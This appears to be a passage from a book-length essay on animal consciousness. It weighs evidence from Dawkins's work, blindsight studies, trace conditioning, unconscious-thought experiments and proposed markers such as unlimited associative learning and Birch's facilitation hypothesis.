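Dawkins has changed her mind about how much complex behaviour shows about awareness. In *Through Our Eyes Only?* (1993) she cited Emil Menzel's study of captive chimpanzees as an example of a situation in which consciousness might be useful. Menzel showed a female called Belle where he had hidden some food. A male called Rock kept taking it from her, so she sat on it instead of eating it. He pushed her off and found it. She began to sit a little way from the food, and he searched around her. Then she started to walk away from it, and after a while that stopped fooling him too. It looks very much as if each was working out what the other was trying to do.

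Eight years later, Dawkins wrote that she had been wrong to use the case in this way. An experiment by Coussi-Korbel with two mangabeys, a kind of monkey, had persuaded her. When only the subordinate male, Rapide, knew where the food was, he would walk past it or go the other way until the dominant male, Boss, was busy elsewhere. But according to Coussi-Korbel's records, on the first trial Rapide simply ran away from Boss, and so led him away from the food by accident. He took several more trials to learn that going the wrong way helped him get the food.

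Belle's and Rapide's finished performances look alike, so the complexity of Belle's tactics does not show whether she planned them or learned them by trial and error. She may still have been cleverer than Rapide. Dawkins thinks that to infer even complex cognition from such cases, researchers would need much stricter controls to show that the animal had worked out what to do before it tried anything. Even this would be evidence only of cognition, which Dawkins insists is logically distinct from consciousness.

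To get closer to experience, Dawkins looks at what animals want. Choosing alone is not enough to show awareness, because plants also choose. Dodder, a parasitic plant, coils round other plants and feeds on them. When Colleen Kelly tied dodder shoots to hawthorn bushes, the shoots were more likely to coil round well-nourished bushes and to grow away from poorly nourished ones, before taking any food from either. Dawkins assumes that most people do not think dodder is conscious, and concludes that it matters how a choice comes about.

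Dawkins borrows a distinction from Edmund Rolls, who studies emotion and the brain. Natural selection can build in a tendency to grow towards light, but not the knowledge that pressing a particular lever is good, because the same lever might deliver a shock in another cage. An animal has to learn this, and may later have to unlearn it. Rolls argues that emotions evolved to guide this kind of learning, by making animals repeat whatever brings good results. Dawkins finds an analogy with people based on such learning "slightly more convincing" than one based on every kind of choice.

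"Slightly" seems about right. An animal may repeat an action because the result feels good, but a reward might also strengthen a habit without any feeling. Rolls himself thought that we can really infer consciousness only where there is language. Still, the distinction excludes the dodder and does not require an animal to be brilliant, so a chicken that learns to push through a heavy door to reach a better cage might qualify.

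In her later book, *Who is Conscious?* (2025), Dawkins gives readers simple questions to ask about the evidence, without trying to persuade them that any particular animal is or is not conscious. She is equally cautious about theories of consciousness. In an introduction to the book, she warns that machines already meet most of the proposed criteria, or soon will. In a companion piece on the website Rorotoko (2026), she says she hopes researchers will look for "computational correlates of consciousness", presumably the kinds of information processing that go with conscious experience, however complicated the resulting behaviour is.

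Research on people could help to identify tasks that require awareness, because people can report what they experienced while doing a task. If people can do a task only when they are aware of what they are doing, an animal's success at it would be better evidence of awareness than any amount of intricate behaviour. Dawkins treats whether the animal is also aware as a question to investigate, since it might do the same task in a different way. The important question for Griffin's argument is whether people can solve unfamiliar problems without being aware of how they are doing it.

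## Do new problems require conscious thought?

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described epileptic patients who had seizures while walking, driving or playing the piano, and who carried on mechanically and, reportedly, without any consciousness. According to Block, the philosopher John Searle noticed that these patients had also lost their flexibility and creativity, and concluded that consciousness helps provide them. This is close to Griffin's effectiveness premise, that conscious thinking handles new problems best.

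A seizure disrupts many things at once, so the patients may have become inflexible because they had lost memory or judgement. A more informative test would remove someone's awareness of one thing and leave the rest of their mind intact, and blindsight comes closer to this.

### Seeing without knowing it

In the early 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz studied a patient known as DB, who seemed to be blind in half of his field of vision after an operation on his visual cortex. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls that Weiskrantz persuaded him to guess what he would be seeing if he could see. To his own surprise, DB could point quite accurately to a light flashed in the blind area, especially if it was large, though he was much worse at moving his eyes to it. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic,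 level-dependent account* reports that he could also tell an X from an O, and did better with larger letters.

Light straying into the healthy half of the visual field does not explain such results. Nobody can detect a spot of light that falls entirely on the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but patients can detect the same spot when it falls on the damaged field around it. *Implicit Selective Attention* lists many other things patients can do without reporting any awareness, including grasping objects, judging the speed of moving objects and telling facial expressions apart. LeDoux adds that threats they do not consciously see can trigger bodily reactions.

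All this shows that the brain can do a lot with information a person does not know he has. The patients' failures are more helpful to Griffin. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. In experiments, patients can locate flashes accurately, but *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* notes that they classify the same flashes as blanks if they have that option. They mostly use the information only when somebody makes them guess.

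Dahi had to think of using water without anyone asking him to guess whether it might be useful. If information goes unused until an individual is aware of it, an animal that combines several pieces of information into a new plan is probably aware of them.

There are exceptions. *Unconscious knowledge* points out that a patient may walk round obstacles in a room without being asked to detect them. Humphrey spent seven years working with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. She eventually ran around a complicated arena, avoiding obstacles and picking up peanuts from the floor, although she stumbled about as if in the dark when she was upset. But walking round obstacles is very routine behaviour, and Helen had years of practice. Neither case shows anyone inventing a new solution using information they were unaware of.

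A more serious problem for Griffin is that blindsight patients lose information as well as awareness. Block remarks that Marcel's example needs "poetic license", because patients don't seem to see shapes in the blind field well enough to pick out a glass of water. A thirsty man might ignore a glass because his brain had registered only a vague blob. To show that awareness makes the difference, researchers would need a patient whose blind field supplied information as good as normal sight, and nobody has found one.

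### The same test in monkeys and mice

In *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig reported testing three monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys needed brighter lights on the affected side of their visual field, but when a light was bright enough, they could touch its position almost perfectly. Cowey and Stoerig then mixed in blank trials, on which the monkeys had to make a different response to indicate that no light had appeared. All three also made this response when lights appeared on the affected side.

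Griffin and Speck saw this as a way to find out whether a monkey was aware of a stimulus. The philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly, however, suggested that the monkeys might have problems with attention or working memory. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also objected that the two tasks had used different displays and been run months apart, and that healthy vision might produce the same pattern if the lights were faint.

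Yoshida and Isa therefore tested two macaques on both tasks in the same sessions, with identical targets. The monkeys responded by moving their eyes. When they had to choose between two positions on the affected side, they were right 94 and 92 per cent of the time. Some of these correct answers must have been guesses. A monkey that detects the target on 80 per cent of trials and guesses on the rest will be right 90 per cent of the time. Allowing for this, the monkeys should have detected about 88 and 85 per cent of the targets when they could also stay still to indicate that there was no target. They detected only 51 and 58 per cent.

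Faint targets on the healthy side did not produce this gap. Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a target appeared, which changes how willing a monkey is to report one when unsure, and found that caution did not explain the result either. They admit that the yes-or-no task means something different to a monkey, which responds to get juice rather than to describe its experience, as a person would.

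Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, have since found a similar pattern in mice. They trained mice to run through a virtual scene towards a target on the left or right, or towards a central one if neither side had a target. After losing the left visual cortex, most mice ran to the centre even when there was a target on the right. When the experimenters removed the central target, many of the same mice ran to the right, and did so more often than when there was no target at all. Of 16 mice, 14 counted as blind on the right, and 8 of those 14 showed the blindsight pattern. Bhatla and colleagues rightly call the lost vision "putatively" conscious.

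Animals with blindsight can also learn using their remaining sight. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys searched with their eyes for a hidden area, and a visual cue signalled when they had found it. They learned where the area was even when the cue appeared on their affected side. But they kept searching after a cue on that side, whereas they stopped after one on the healthy side. They may therefore have learned something new from a cue they were unaware of, though they seem not to have been confident in it.

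### Perhaps the patients see a little

Some researchers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. They think patients have a faint experience but deny seeing anything because it is so unlike ordinary sight. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, replicated the usual findings with a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that her vision was conscious but severely degraded. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose from a graded scale, such as one from "no experience" through "weak experience" to a clear one.

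In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, all eight patients with blindness caused by brain damage reported at least occasional sensations connected with what appeared in the blind field, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One said, "I could sense there was movement". A plain yes-or-no question probably misses some awareness. However, some patients' sensations may have come from moving their eyes, and these reports don't prove that the other successful guesses were conscious too.

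If blindsight is faint conscious vision, one famous example of competent behaviour without consciousness would no longer count, which would help Griffin. But he could no longer say that patients fail to use the information because they are unconscious of it. Their experience and their information would both be weak, and either could explain why they don't reach for the glass.

### The tone and the puff of air

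Griffin and Speck also relied on a much simpler kind of learning. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people and rabbits learn to blink at the tone. In "delay" conditioning the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives, whereas in "trace" conditioning there is a short gap between the tone and the puff.

In a 1998 study by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, volunteers watched a silent film while hearing two sounds, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards they answered true-or-false questions about what had followed what. In the trace version, where a gap separated the sound from the puff, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink at the right sound. In the delay version, which had no gap, people learned whether they had noticed or not. Clark and Squire's group suggested that a person has to keep the sound in mind across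 the gap, and that doing this requires awareness.

Griffin and Speck concluded that an animal that learns across a gap is probably aware that the signal predicts the puff. They also cited a 2002 review by Peter Lovibond and David Shanks, who went further than Clark and Squire and found little convincing evidence that people learn any such association without awareness. Lovibond and Shanks thought that many experiments had underestimated what people knew by asking too late or asking the wrong questions. In some experiments with electric shocks, people began to sweat more in response to the signal only when they realised that it predicted a shock.

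The claim about people has held up fairly well. In 2016 Gabrielle Weidemann and colleagues hid the connection between a picture and a puff of air by making each part of a separate task. Many people never noticed the connection and did not learn to blink in response to the picture, although they were attending to the pictures. Telling people about the connection greatly increased their blinking, which is evidence that awareness helps to cause the learning. Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies of fear conditioning in 2020. They found no convincing evidence that it occurs in people who are unaware of the connection, and claims that it does were less common in the better studies.

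There is also evidence on the other side. In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and, after a gap, released pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers learned to sniff differently at the tones and still did so after waking, although they did not know they had learned anything. Sleepers can have experiences, since they dream, so this is not a clear case of learning without consciousness. But it weakens the claim that they must have understood the connection between the tones and the smells.

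Applying any of this to animals is harder still. Fruit flies can also learn to associate a smell with a shock that comes after a gap. If trace conditioning is strong evidence of awareness in rabbits, it should be at least some evidence of awareness in flies. Griffin, who took the possibility of conscious bees seriously, might have accepted that. But the human experiments measure how often people learn the task when they are unaware of the connection, whereas the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability that a creature that was never conscious of anything would learn it. Flies may have evolved an unconscious way of bridging the gap that people lack or seldom use.

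The task is not very new to the animal either, because it usually encounters the same signal and puff dozens of times. The awareness that Clark and Squire measured was knowledge of what predicted what. A questionnaire can show that a volunteer had this knowledge and could report it, so the answers are primarily evidence of access consciousness.

### Goals, rules and swinging pliers

Some psychologists have claimed that people can pursue goals, compare options and learn rules without being aware of it. If so, unconscious thinking might handle new problems quite well.

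In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave students a word puzzle that contained words like "win" and "succeed". These students then found more words in other puzzles than students who had seen neutral words, apparently without realising that the first puzzle had affected them. In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed attempts to replicate this, though a later meta-analysis of similar experiments found a small average effect. Even if the effect is real, the students knew they were doing puzzles. The words may have made them try harder, but the students did not solve anything unconsciously.

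In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues had volunteers read descriptions of several cars and then either think about them or do anagrams for a few minutes. When the descriptions were complicated, the people who did anagrams more often preferred the best car. Dijksterhuis inferred that they had kept weighing the options unconsciously, and had done it better than the people who weighed them consciously. Griffin's premise requires this comparison between conscious and unconscious thought, and the result goes against him. But in 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people and found no advantage for those who did anagrams.

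Experiments on rule learning have held up better. In the 1960s Arthur Reber asked students to memorise strings of letters without telling them that the strings followed complicated rules. The students later did better than chance at judging whether new strings followed the rules, although they could not state them. Critics have replied that the students may only have recognised familiar pairs and triplets of letters, and may have been aware of doing so. In either case, they were applying something they had practised to similar examples rather than finding a new kind of solution.

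In 1931 Norman Maier ran one of the oldest and best experiments on new solutions. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. A good solution is to fasten something heavy, such as a pair of pliers, to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and brushed against a cord, as if by accident, so that it swayed. Many then solved the problem within about a minute, but most of them did not mention the swaying cord when he asked how they had thought of the solution.

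Maier's volunteers seem to have found a new solution by a process they knew little about. But they consciously saw the cords, knew what they wanted to do, and were aware of the idea once they had it. They may also have noticed the hint and forgotten it. The experiment is evidence that the decisive step can be unconscious, but not that people could have solved the problem without being conscious of any of it.

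Neurological disorders provide further evidence. In anarchic hand, for example, a person's hand performs actions that he says he does not intend. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* notes that unconscious actions in such disorders can be quite sophisticated, and may even include handling tools, but take no account of the circumstances. Tool use alone is therefore weaker evidence of consciousness than Griffin and Speck supposed. But the disorders also slightly support their view, because meeting a novel challenge requires fitting an action to the circumstances.

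There is plenty of evidence that people can do familiar things without awareness, but much less that they can solve truly new problems without it. This gives the effectiveness premise some support. The support would be stronger if researchers had found that unconscious thinking fails at new problems even when it has the same information as conscious thinking. Mostly they have found that people are conscious of new problems while solving them, which was already clear from everyday experience.

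### Would animals use the best method?

The selection premise, which says that animals probably use the most effective means, can now have a number attached to it. Suppose that conscious thinking would solve a certain problem 60 times in 100, and unconscious thinking 20 times in 100. If conscious animals always think consciously about such problems, the likelihood ratio for success is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. But suppose they do so only one time in ten. They will then succeed 24 times in 100, and the ratio falls to 1.2. More generally:

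likelihood ratio = 1 + u × (e − 1)

Here *e* is how many times more successful conscious thinking is than unconscious thinking, and *u* is the proportion of such problems on which a conscious animal thinks consciously. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a sceptic's probability that the animal is conscious from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

Conscious animals may not have evolved to think consciously about new problems often. Natural selection keeps whatever works better than the available alternatives, and *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* stresses that it can produce results no engineer would choose. The biologist Bjørn Grinde, commenting on Ristau's account of Griffin's work, points out that unconscious processes are faster and use less energy. He suspects that consciousness may offer only a limited survival advantage, although he thinks it probably evolved for complex decisions.

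Speed matters less to an orangutan trying to get a peanut out of a tube than to a bird with a hawk overhead, and Dahi took more than eight minutes to fetch his first mouthful of water. The energy argument is also weaker than it looks for an animal that can already think consciously, because much of the energy goes into building and maintaining the brain. Grinde's points are better reasons to doubt that a species evolved conscious thinking than to doubt that a conscious animal would use it on a hard problem.

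In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2025) argues instead that the brain structures behind consciousness require so many resources that evolution would soon have reduced or removed them if they brought no benefit. This is a good reason to think that consciousness does something useful in the animals that have it, but it does not show which animals are conscious or that the benefit lies in solving new problems.

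Veit himself thinks that consciousness helps animals weigh things that are hard to compare, such as getting food against the risk of being eaten. Animals must do this constantly, and he suggests that pleasant and unpleasant feelings give them a common currency for it. Hungry animals have faced this choice for hundreds of millions of years, so it is not a new problem. If Veit is right, researchers should look at how animals make ordinary trade-offs. He concedes that it will still be hard to tell conscious evaluation from the unconscious kind.

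In response to worries about the resources that conscious thinking requires, Griffin and Speck suggested that simple conscious thinking might be a core function of any central nervous system, and might take up a larger share of the activity in a small brain than in a large one. They thought several thousand neurons might be enough for it, and a honeybee has nearly a million.

Griffin and Speck suggest that conscious thought might be an efficient use of a small brain. Such a brain has little room to store a separate response to everything that might happen, so a single method for comparing possible actions could save space. Descartes used a similar contrast, between a universal instrument and a collection of special parts, to argue that animals lack reason. But the saving comes from having a general method, and Griffin and Speck give no reason to think that the method would take up less room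 if the bee were conscious of using it. Their suggestion answers the objection that only large brains have room for consciousness, but it doesn't provide evidence that small brains are conscious.

### From available information to experience

Suppose all the doubtful evidence turned out in Griffin's favour, so that people cannot solve truly new problems unless they are aware of the relevant facts, and animals work in the same way. If Dahi's solution was truly new, what he knew about water and peanuts would have been access-conscious, but it would not follow that he experienced anything.

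Block thinks arguments from blindsight often hide this gap. A patient loses both the experience of the glass and the ability to use information about it. The observer sees that the patient cannot use the information and concludes that experience makes information usable. But the mechanism that provides access makes information usable, and experience may or may not be part of that mechanism.

Block illustrates the point with an imaginary "superblindsight" patient, who has learned to prompt himself. Without anyone asking, he finds himself knowing that there is an X in his blind field, and he can use this knowledge as he likes, although he has no visual experience of the X. As far as anyone knows, no real patient is like this. Such a patient could reach for the glass without seeing it in the ordinary sense, and everything Griffin inferred from flexible behaviour would be true of him except the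 visual experience.

Griffin therefore needs another premise to connect access with experience, and the strongest candidate is that they are the same thing. Supporters of global workspace theory, such as Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, hold that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once, and Dehaene doubts that experience is anything more than this. If Dahi did reason, anyone who agrees can infer that he had conscious experience.

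Humphrey rejects this premise. He thinks such a workspace became common among animals long before any of them had experiences, and that most species still have only something like blindsight in all their senses. In his view, experience later gave some animals a sense of self. He describes in detail how this could have happened, but calls his account "something of a try-on", and he does not show that the early animals felt nothing. His view is useful here mainly because it coherently allows an animal to solve a new problem with globally available information and have no experience of doing so.

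A more modest premise is that experience helps to provide access in brains like ours, even if some other kind of system could provide it without experience. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which plays a part in the calculations even though an electrical computer might do the same ones without water. He uses, but does not endorse, a model proposed by the psychologist Daniel Schacter in which experience has this sort of role, as a gateway between specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces, and the system that controls reasoning and action.

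This premise suits Griffin and Speck better than the claim that access and experience are identical, because they also argued that central nervous systems work in much the same way across many species. It would make the inference stronger for an orangutan, whose brain is built much like a person's, than for a bee. But it makes Griffin's argument from behaviour depend on his argument from brains, so the two are no longer independent evidence. The claim that access and experience are identical has a different drawback, which is that the problem would no longer have to be new, because any good evidence that an animal's information is widely available to it would do just as well.

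## Narrower behavioural markers proposed since Griffin

If what matters is whether an animal's information is widely available to it, researchers can test for particular abilities that seem to depend on such information. They can repeat these tests on many animals, rather than wait for an orangutan to think of something new. Several researchers have proposed lists of such abilities since Griffin's death. These are much easier to test for than general versatility, but researchers still need a reason to think that an unconscious animal would probably lack the abilities on each list.

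### Unlimited associative learning

Romanes counted any learning from experience as a sign of mind. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka set a much higher standard, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn about an open-ended range of things and keep building on what it has learned. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, describes its main components:

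- Novel compound stimuli. The animal can learn what a combination of features means, such as an object that is red, green and sour, even if the combination triggers no reflex and has never meant anything to it before.
- Chains of association. If a light has come to predict food, a sound that predicts the light can acquire value too, although food has never directly followed the sound.
- Learning across a time gap. This is trace conditioning, as with the tone and the puff of air.
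- Flexible revaluation. If something that used to predict food starts to predict a shock, the animal can revise its response.

This improves on the novelty premise. An inherited routine may happen to fit an unfamiliar leaf or a piece of wire, but no animal could inherit a separate response to every combination of colour, taste and sound that an experimenter might invent. An animal that can learn such combinations must have some general way of doing so. Proponents still have to show that this general way of learning involves consciousness.

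Ginsburg and Jablonka call such learning a "transition marker" of consciousness and do not claim that consciousness consists of it. A transition marker is a feature whose presence shows that a lineage has gone through a major evolutionary change. They took the idea from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who treated open-ended heredity as a sign that the change from chemistry to life was complete. They think that most vertebrates, some arthropods and the cephalopods have made the transition to consciousness, and that the first animals to do so lived more than 500 million years ago.

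Birch later joined Ginsburg and Jablonka in setting out the argument. They list eight hallmarks of consciousness:

- making information globally available in the brain
- binding features into a single object
- selective attention
- representing things beyond oneself
- integrating information over time
- evaluating things as good or bad
- acting through a body
- distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world

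Researchers disagree about which of these hallmarks are necessary for consciousness, but Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka think most would agree that an animal with all eight is conscious. If unlimited associative learning requires all eight, an animal capable of it must be conscious. They apply the argument only to evolved animals, because a designer might produce the learning without the hallmarks.

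Some evidence suggests that the learning requires at least one of the hallmarks, attention. In Clark and Squire's experiment, the silent film seems to have distracted some volunteers and so stopped them from learning across the gap. But attention is not enough for consciousness, since blindsight patients can attend to things in the blind part of their visual field. A marker can also depend on a theory even when none is stated. Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning and the other components are each clear evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories.

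Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, doubt that trace conditioning requires consciousness. An insect's brain might bridge the gap between the signal and what follows simply by keeping some neurons firing after the signal has stopped. They also cite reports of trace conditioning in patients in a vegetative state, although these patients may have some awareness that doctors fail to detect.

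The components are supposed to form a natural cluster with shared mechanisms, so an animal with one of them should usually have the others. Researchers could test this prediction by looking for species that have some of the abilities but not others. But in their contribution to Birch, Broom and colleagues (2022), *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*, Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein object that a list of abilities cannot by itself distinguish a cluster from a "clutter", a collection of features that merely happen to occur together. They think researchers need to know what kind of brain mechanism produces the abilities and why it should also produce consciousness.

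Even if the abilities do cluster, they provide less evidence than the length of the list suggests. Suppose each of the four abilities had a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If they were independent, the combined ratio for an animal with all four would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. But if a single mechanism produces all four, an animal with one will nearly always have the rest, and the combined ratio stays close to 2. Ginsburg and Jablonka need the abilities to share mechanisms, so they cannot also count each one as separate evidence.

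Gutfreund (2018), in *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, objects that their account of how this learning evolved would work just as well without consciousness. A marker need not be an effect of what it indicates, so this objection is not decisive. But it does mean that the case for the marker depends entirely on whether the eight hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness. Most of them are forms of cognition, so a sceptic who doubts that access guarantees experience will also doubt that the hallmarks do.

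### Trade-offs and goals

In *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt judge whether an animal consciously perceives mainly by whether its brain contains detailed maps of what its senses detect. They rely mainly on behaviour to judge whether it has feelings. An animal meets this second criterion if, for example, it learns a new whole-body action through reward or punishment, weighs costs against benefits, shows frustration when an expected reward does not come, or seeks out painkillers. Reflexes do not count. They conclude that all vertebrates are conscious, as are arthropods and cephalopods.

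These criteria do not require an animal to be clever, so they suit Dawkins's suggestion that pain and pleasure may be much older than problem-solving. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, describe an experiment in which rats could reach a sugar solution only by entering a cold chamber. The sweeter the solution, the colder the chamber they would tolerate. Iguanas and hermit crabs have made similar trade-offs. Veit thinks feelings provide a common currency for such comparisons. Birch, Schnell and Clayton rightly leave open whether the animals feel anything, since combining information from two senses may not require consciousness.

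Gutfreund objects to lists like Feinberg and Mallatt's because they start from features that accompany consciousness in people, without any knowledge of why they do. He compares this to noticing that pelicans have a large wingspan and fly fast, then using wingspan to predict speed in other birds. That method would wrongly predict that falcons are slow and marabou storks are fast. The comparison is a little unfair, since Feinberg and Mallatt have a theory of why their features matter, but no one can rely on their list unless that theory is right.

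Another indicator is goal-directed behaviour, which Pennartz and colleagues define more strictly than people do in everyday speech. The animal must expect a particular outcome and know that its own action causes it. A rat may press a lever because it expects this to produce food, or from habit. To tell which, experimenters let the rat eat its fill of that food and then give it the lever again, usually without delivering any food, so that it cannot learn anything new. A rat pressing from habit will keep going, while one that was working for the food soon slows down because it no longer wants it.

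Pennartz and colleagues pair this with model-based learning, in which the animal builds an internal model of what leads to what and uses it to make decisions on the spot. Citing Griffin and Speck, they think consciousness helps an animal make complex decisions by giving it an overview of its situation. This is close to the effectiveness premise. Unlike Griffin and Speck, they concede that neither goal-directed behaviour nor model-based learning strictly requires consciousness, because an animal might use its internal model without being aware of it.

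Their solution is to combine six indicators into a graded assessment, somewhat like the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use for unresponsive patients. This works best when the indicators have different weaknesses. Goal-directed behaviour and episodic memory share a weakness, since an animal might have both without feeling anything. Evidence from brain anatomy, another of the six, is unaffected by how well an unconscious animal could behave, but interpreting it requires knowing which structures matter for consciousness.

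### The facilitation hypothesis

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, tries to do without a full theory of consciousness. One alternative to such a theory, which he attributes to the philosopher Michael Tye, is to assume that similar behaviour has similar causes unless there is a reason to think otherwise. People learn to avoid harmful things partly because those things hurt, so an animal that learns to avoid them presumably feels pain too. But a worm with 302 neurons can learn a kind of avoidance, and so can a rat's spinal cord after surgeons have disconnected it from the brain. Excluding the spinal cord requires some idea of which behaviours involve consciousness.

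Birch therefore proposes one modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, that consciously perceiving something improves a cluster of abilities in relation to it, compared with perceiving it unconsciously. *How Should We Go About Looking For Invertebrate Consciousness?*, Faunalytics' summary of his paper, lists the candidates as trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning. In reversal learning, the animal has to change its choice when the rewarded and unrewarded options swap. In cross-modal learning, it connects information from different senses. Bees seem to be capable of all three.

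The test checks both whether an animal has the abilities and whether masking disrupts them. Masking a stimulus means keeping people from noticing it, for example by presenting another immediately afterwards. If consciousness improves the whole cluster of abilities, masking should disrupt all of them at once and leave other abilities alone. In the collection of short answers, Andrew Crump gives the example of two visual illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, a line looks longer when it lies nearer the point where two slanting lines meet, and masking abolishes the effect in people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks bigger when small circles surround it, and this works even when people do not consciously see the display. If an animal lost the Ponzo illusion but kept the Ebbinghaus one when the pictures appeared only very briefly, its resemblance to people would be hard to explain by general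 cleverness.

Birch thus makes the comparison between conscious and unconscious processing that Griffin and Speck left out, and makes it within a single animal.

The assumption could still be wrong. Gottlieb points out that consciousness may be an evolutionary by-product with little use, in which case it would probably not improve anything. Or perhaps people never perceive things unconsciously, as those who think blindsight is faint conscious vision suspect, which would leave nothing to compare conscious perception with. Matthias Michel, also writing in the collection, makes the more practical objection that nobody yet knows what unconscious minds can do. He cites research suggesting that when you reach for a cup of coffee, a separate, unconscious visual process guides your hand, even though what you consciously see seems to guide it. He thinks researchers should first find out which abilities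 consciousness improves in people.

### A cue that helps or misleads

In *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) found a case in which people behave in opposite ways depending on whether they consciously see something, and looked for the same reversal in monkeys. They tested four macaques and 145 people, according to Crump and Birch's *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*.

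In one task, the subject had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right of a screen. Just before it appeared, a star flashed on the opposite side. The star therefore predicted the target's location, but a subject could use it only after learning to look away from the star. On some trials the star stayed on for 250 milliseconds, which is long enough for most people to see it. On others it lasted only 17 or 33 milliseconds, and people said they had not seen it. Comparison trials had a star on both sides, so the stars did not indicate where the target would appear.

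People and monkeys both found the target faster after the long flash than on the comparison trials. Both were slower after the brief flash, because the star had drawn their attention to the wrong side and they did not learn to correct for it.

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, a summary by the same team, describes a second task. Thirty-six people had to guess which of two treasure chests on a screen held a reward, and a star always marked the empty one. When they could see the star, they easily learned to choose the other chest. When it was too brief to see, they did worse than chance, and guessing would produce a result this far from 50 per cent only about 2 times in 100. With the brief star, the monkeys chose correctly on 43.5 per cent of trials and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of attempts. Guessing would produce such a result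 fewer than 2 times in 10,000.

The monkeys' mistakes make this better evidence than successful performance alone. The brief flash had the opposite effect to the long one, and strengthening a signal does not usually reverse its effect, so there are probably two processes at work. One pulls attention towards any flash, and the other treats the flash as a clue and overrules the pull. If the monkeys had succeeded with the long flash and merely guessed after the brief one, a single process could have explained the results, since a faint signal might have no effect and a stronger one some effect. In people, the second process goes with seeing the star. The same monkeys show both kinds of behaviour, whereas when Betty bent her wire, nobody knew how a crow would have behaved if it had been handling the problem unconsciously.

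The main worry is that the second process may need a stronger signal, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Ben-Haim and colleagues dealt with this fairly well in people. Partway through, they told some of the volunteers about the brief stars. Many then reported seeing them and did nearly as well as people who had seen the long ones, although the flashes were no stronger. In another version, the experimenters explained the rule from the start, so there was nothing to learn, and the reversal still occurred. However, telling people what to look for may also have made them pay more attention, which could strengthen the signal in the brain. The experimenters could not tell the monkeys what to look for, and Crump and Birch note that applying these results to macaques requires an argument from analogy. They find it persuasive because macaque brains are so like ours, but that likeness already makes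 it very plausible that macaques are conscious, and the argument would not reassure a critic about bees.

Hampton (2021), in *Animal consciousness*, calls the experiments elegant but doubts that they should persuade anyone who was undecided. He thinks they add another parallel between people and monkeys to a long list that includes blindsight. He also asks why people would need consciousness just to look away from a star, when they can learn grammar and complicated movements without it. Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, considers the reasoning circular because it assumes that an animal that responds like a person also feels like one, which is what the experiment was meant to find out.

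The charge of circularity is too strong. Ben-Haim and colleagues learned from people's reports that the reversal accompanies awareness in humans, then extended this to monkeys by analogy, which is a risky inference. Gutfreund is right that the behaviour would look the same if neither process involved any experience. An animal with only one process is unlikely to show the reversal, but an unconscious animal with two would show it as readily as a conscious one. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often the second process occurs without consciousness, which the experiment does not measure. Ben-Haim and colleagues almost concede this when they claim evidence of conscious awareness "or a similarly characterized processing mode".

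Crump and Birch suggest that experimenters could lengthen the flash gradually and look for a sudden change in an animal's performance, say at 50 milliseconds. They could then check whether the same threshold appears in trace conditioning, reversal learning and other abilities linked to consciousness in people. If it did, signal strength would be a less convincing explanation, since there is no obvious reason why such different tasks should all need the same strength of signal. A shared threshold in bees would be impressive evidence that some special kind of processing switches on at that point, though it might show only that information becomes widely available in the bee's brain.

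### Too narrow or too broad

All these proposals start from the human case, so researchers have to decide how closely an animal must match it. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem. Only humans will have the feature if researchers describe it in too much detail, but almost anything will have it if the description is too loose.

Global workspace theory, for example, holds that the workspace in people sends information to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and much else. Following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, Birch asks how many of these systems an animal could lack and still be conscious. If it needs all of them, no other animal qualifies, because none has human language, but if any sort of broadcasting is enough, very simple robots qualify. The human evidence cannot settle where to draw the line, because it comes almost entirely from people who have the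 whole system. Using evidence from other animals would require already knowing which of them are conscious, which is what the theory was supposed to determine.

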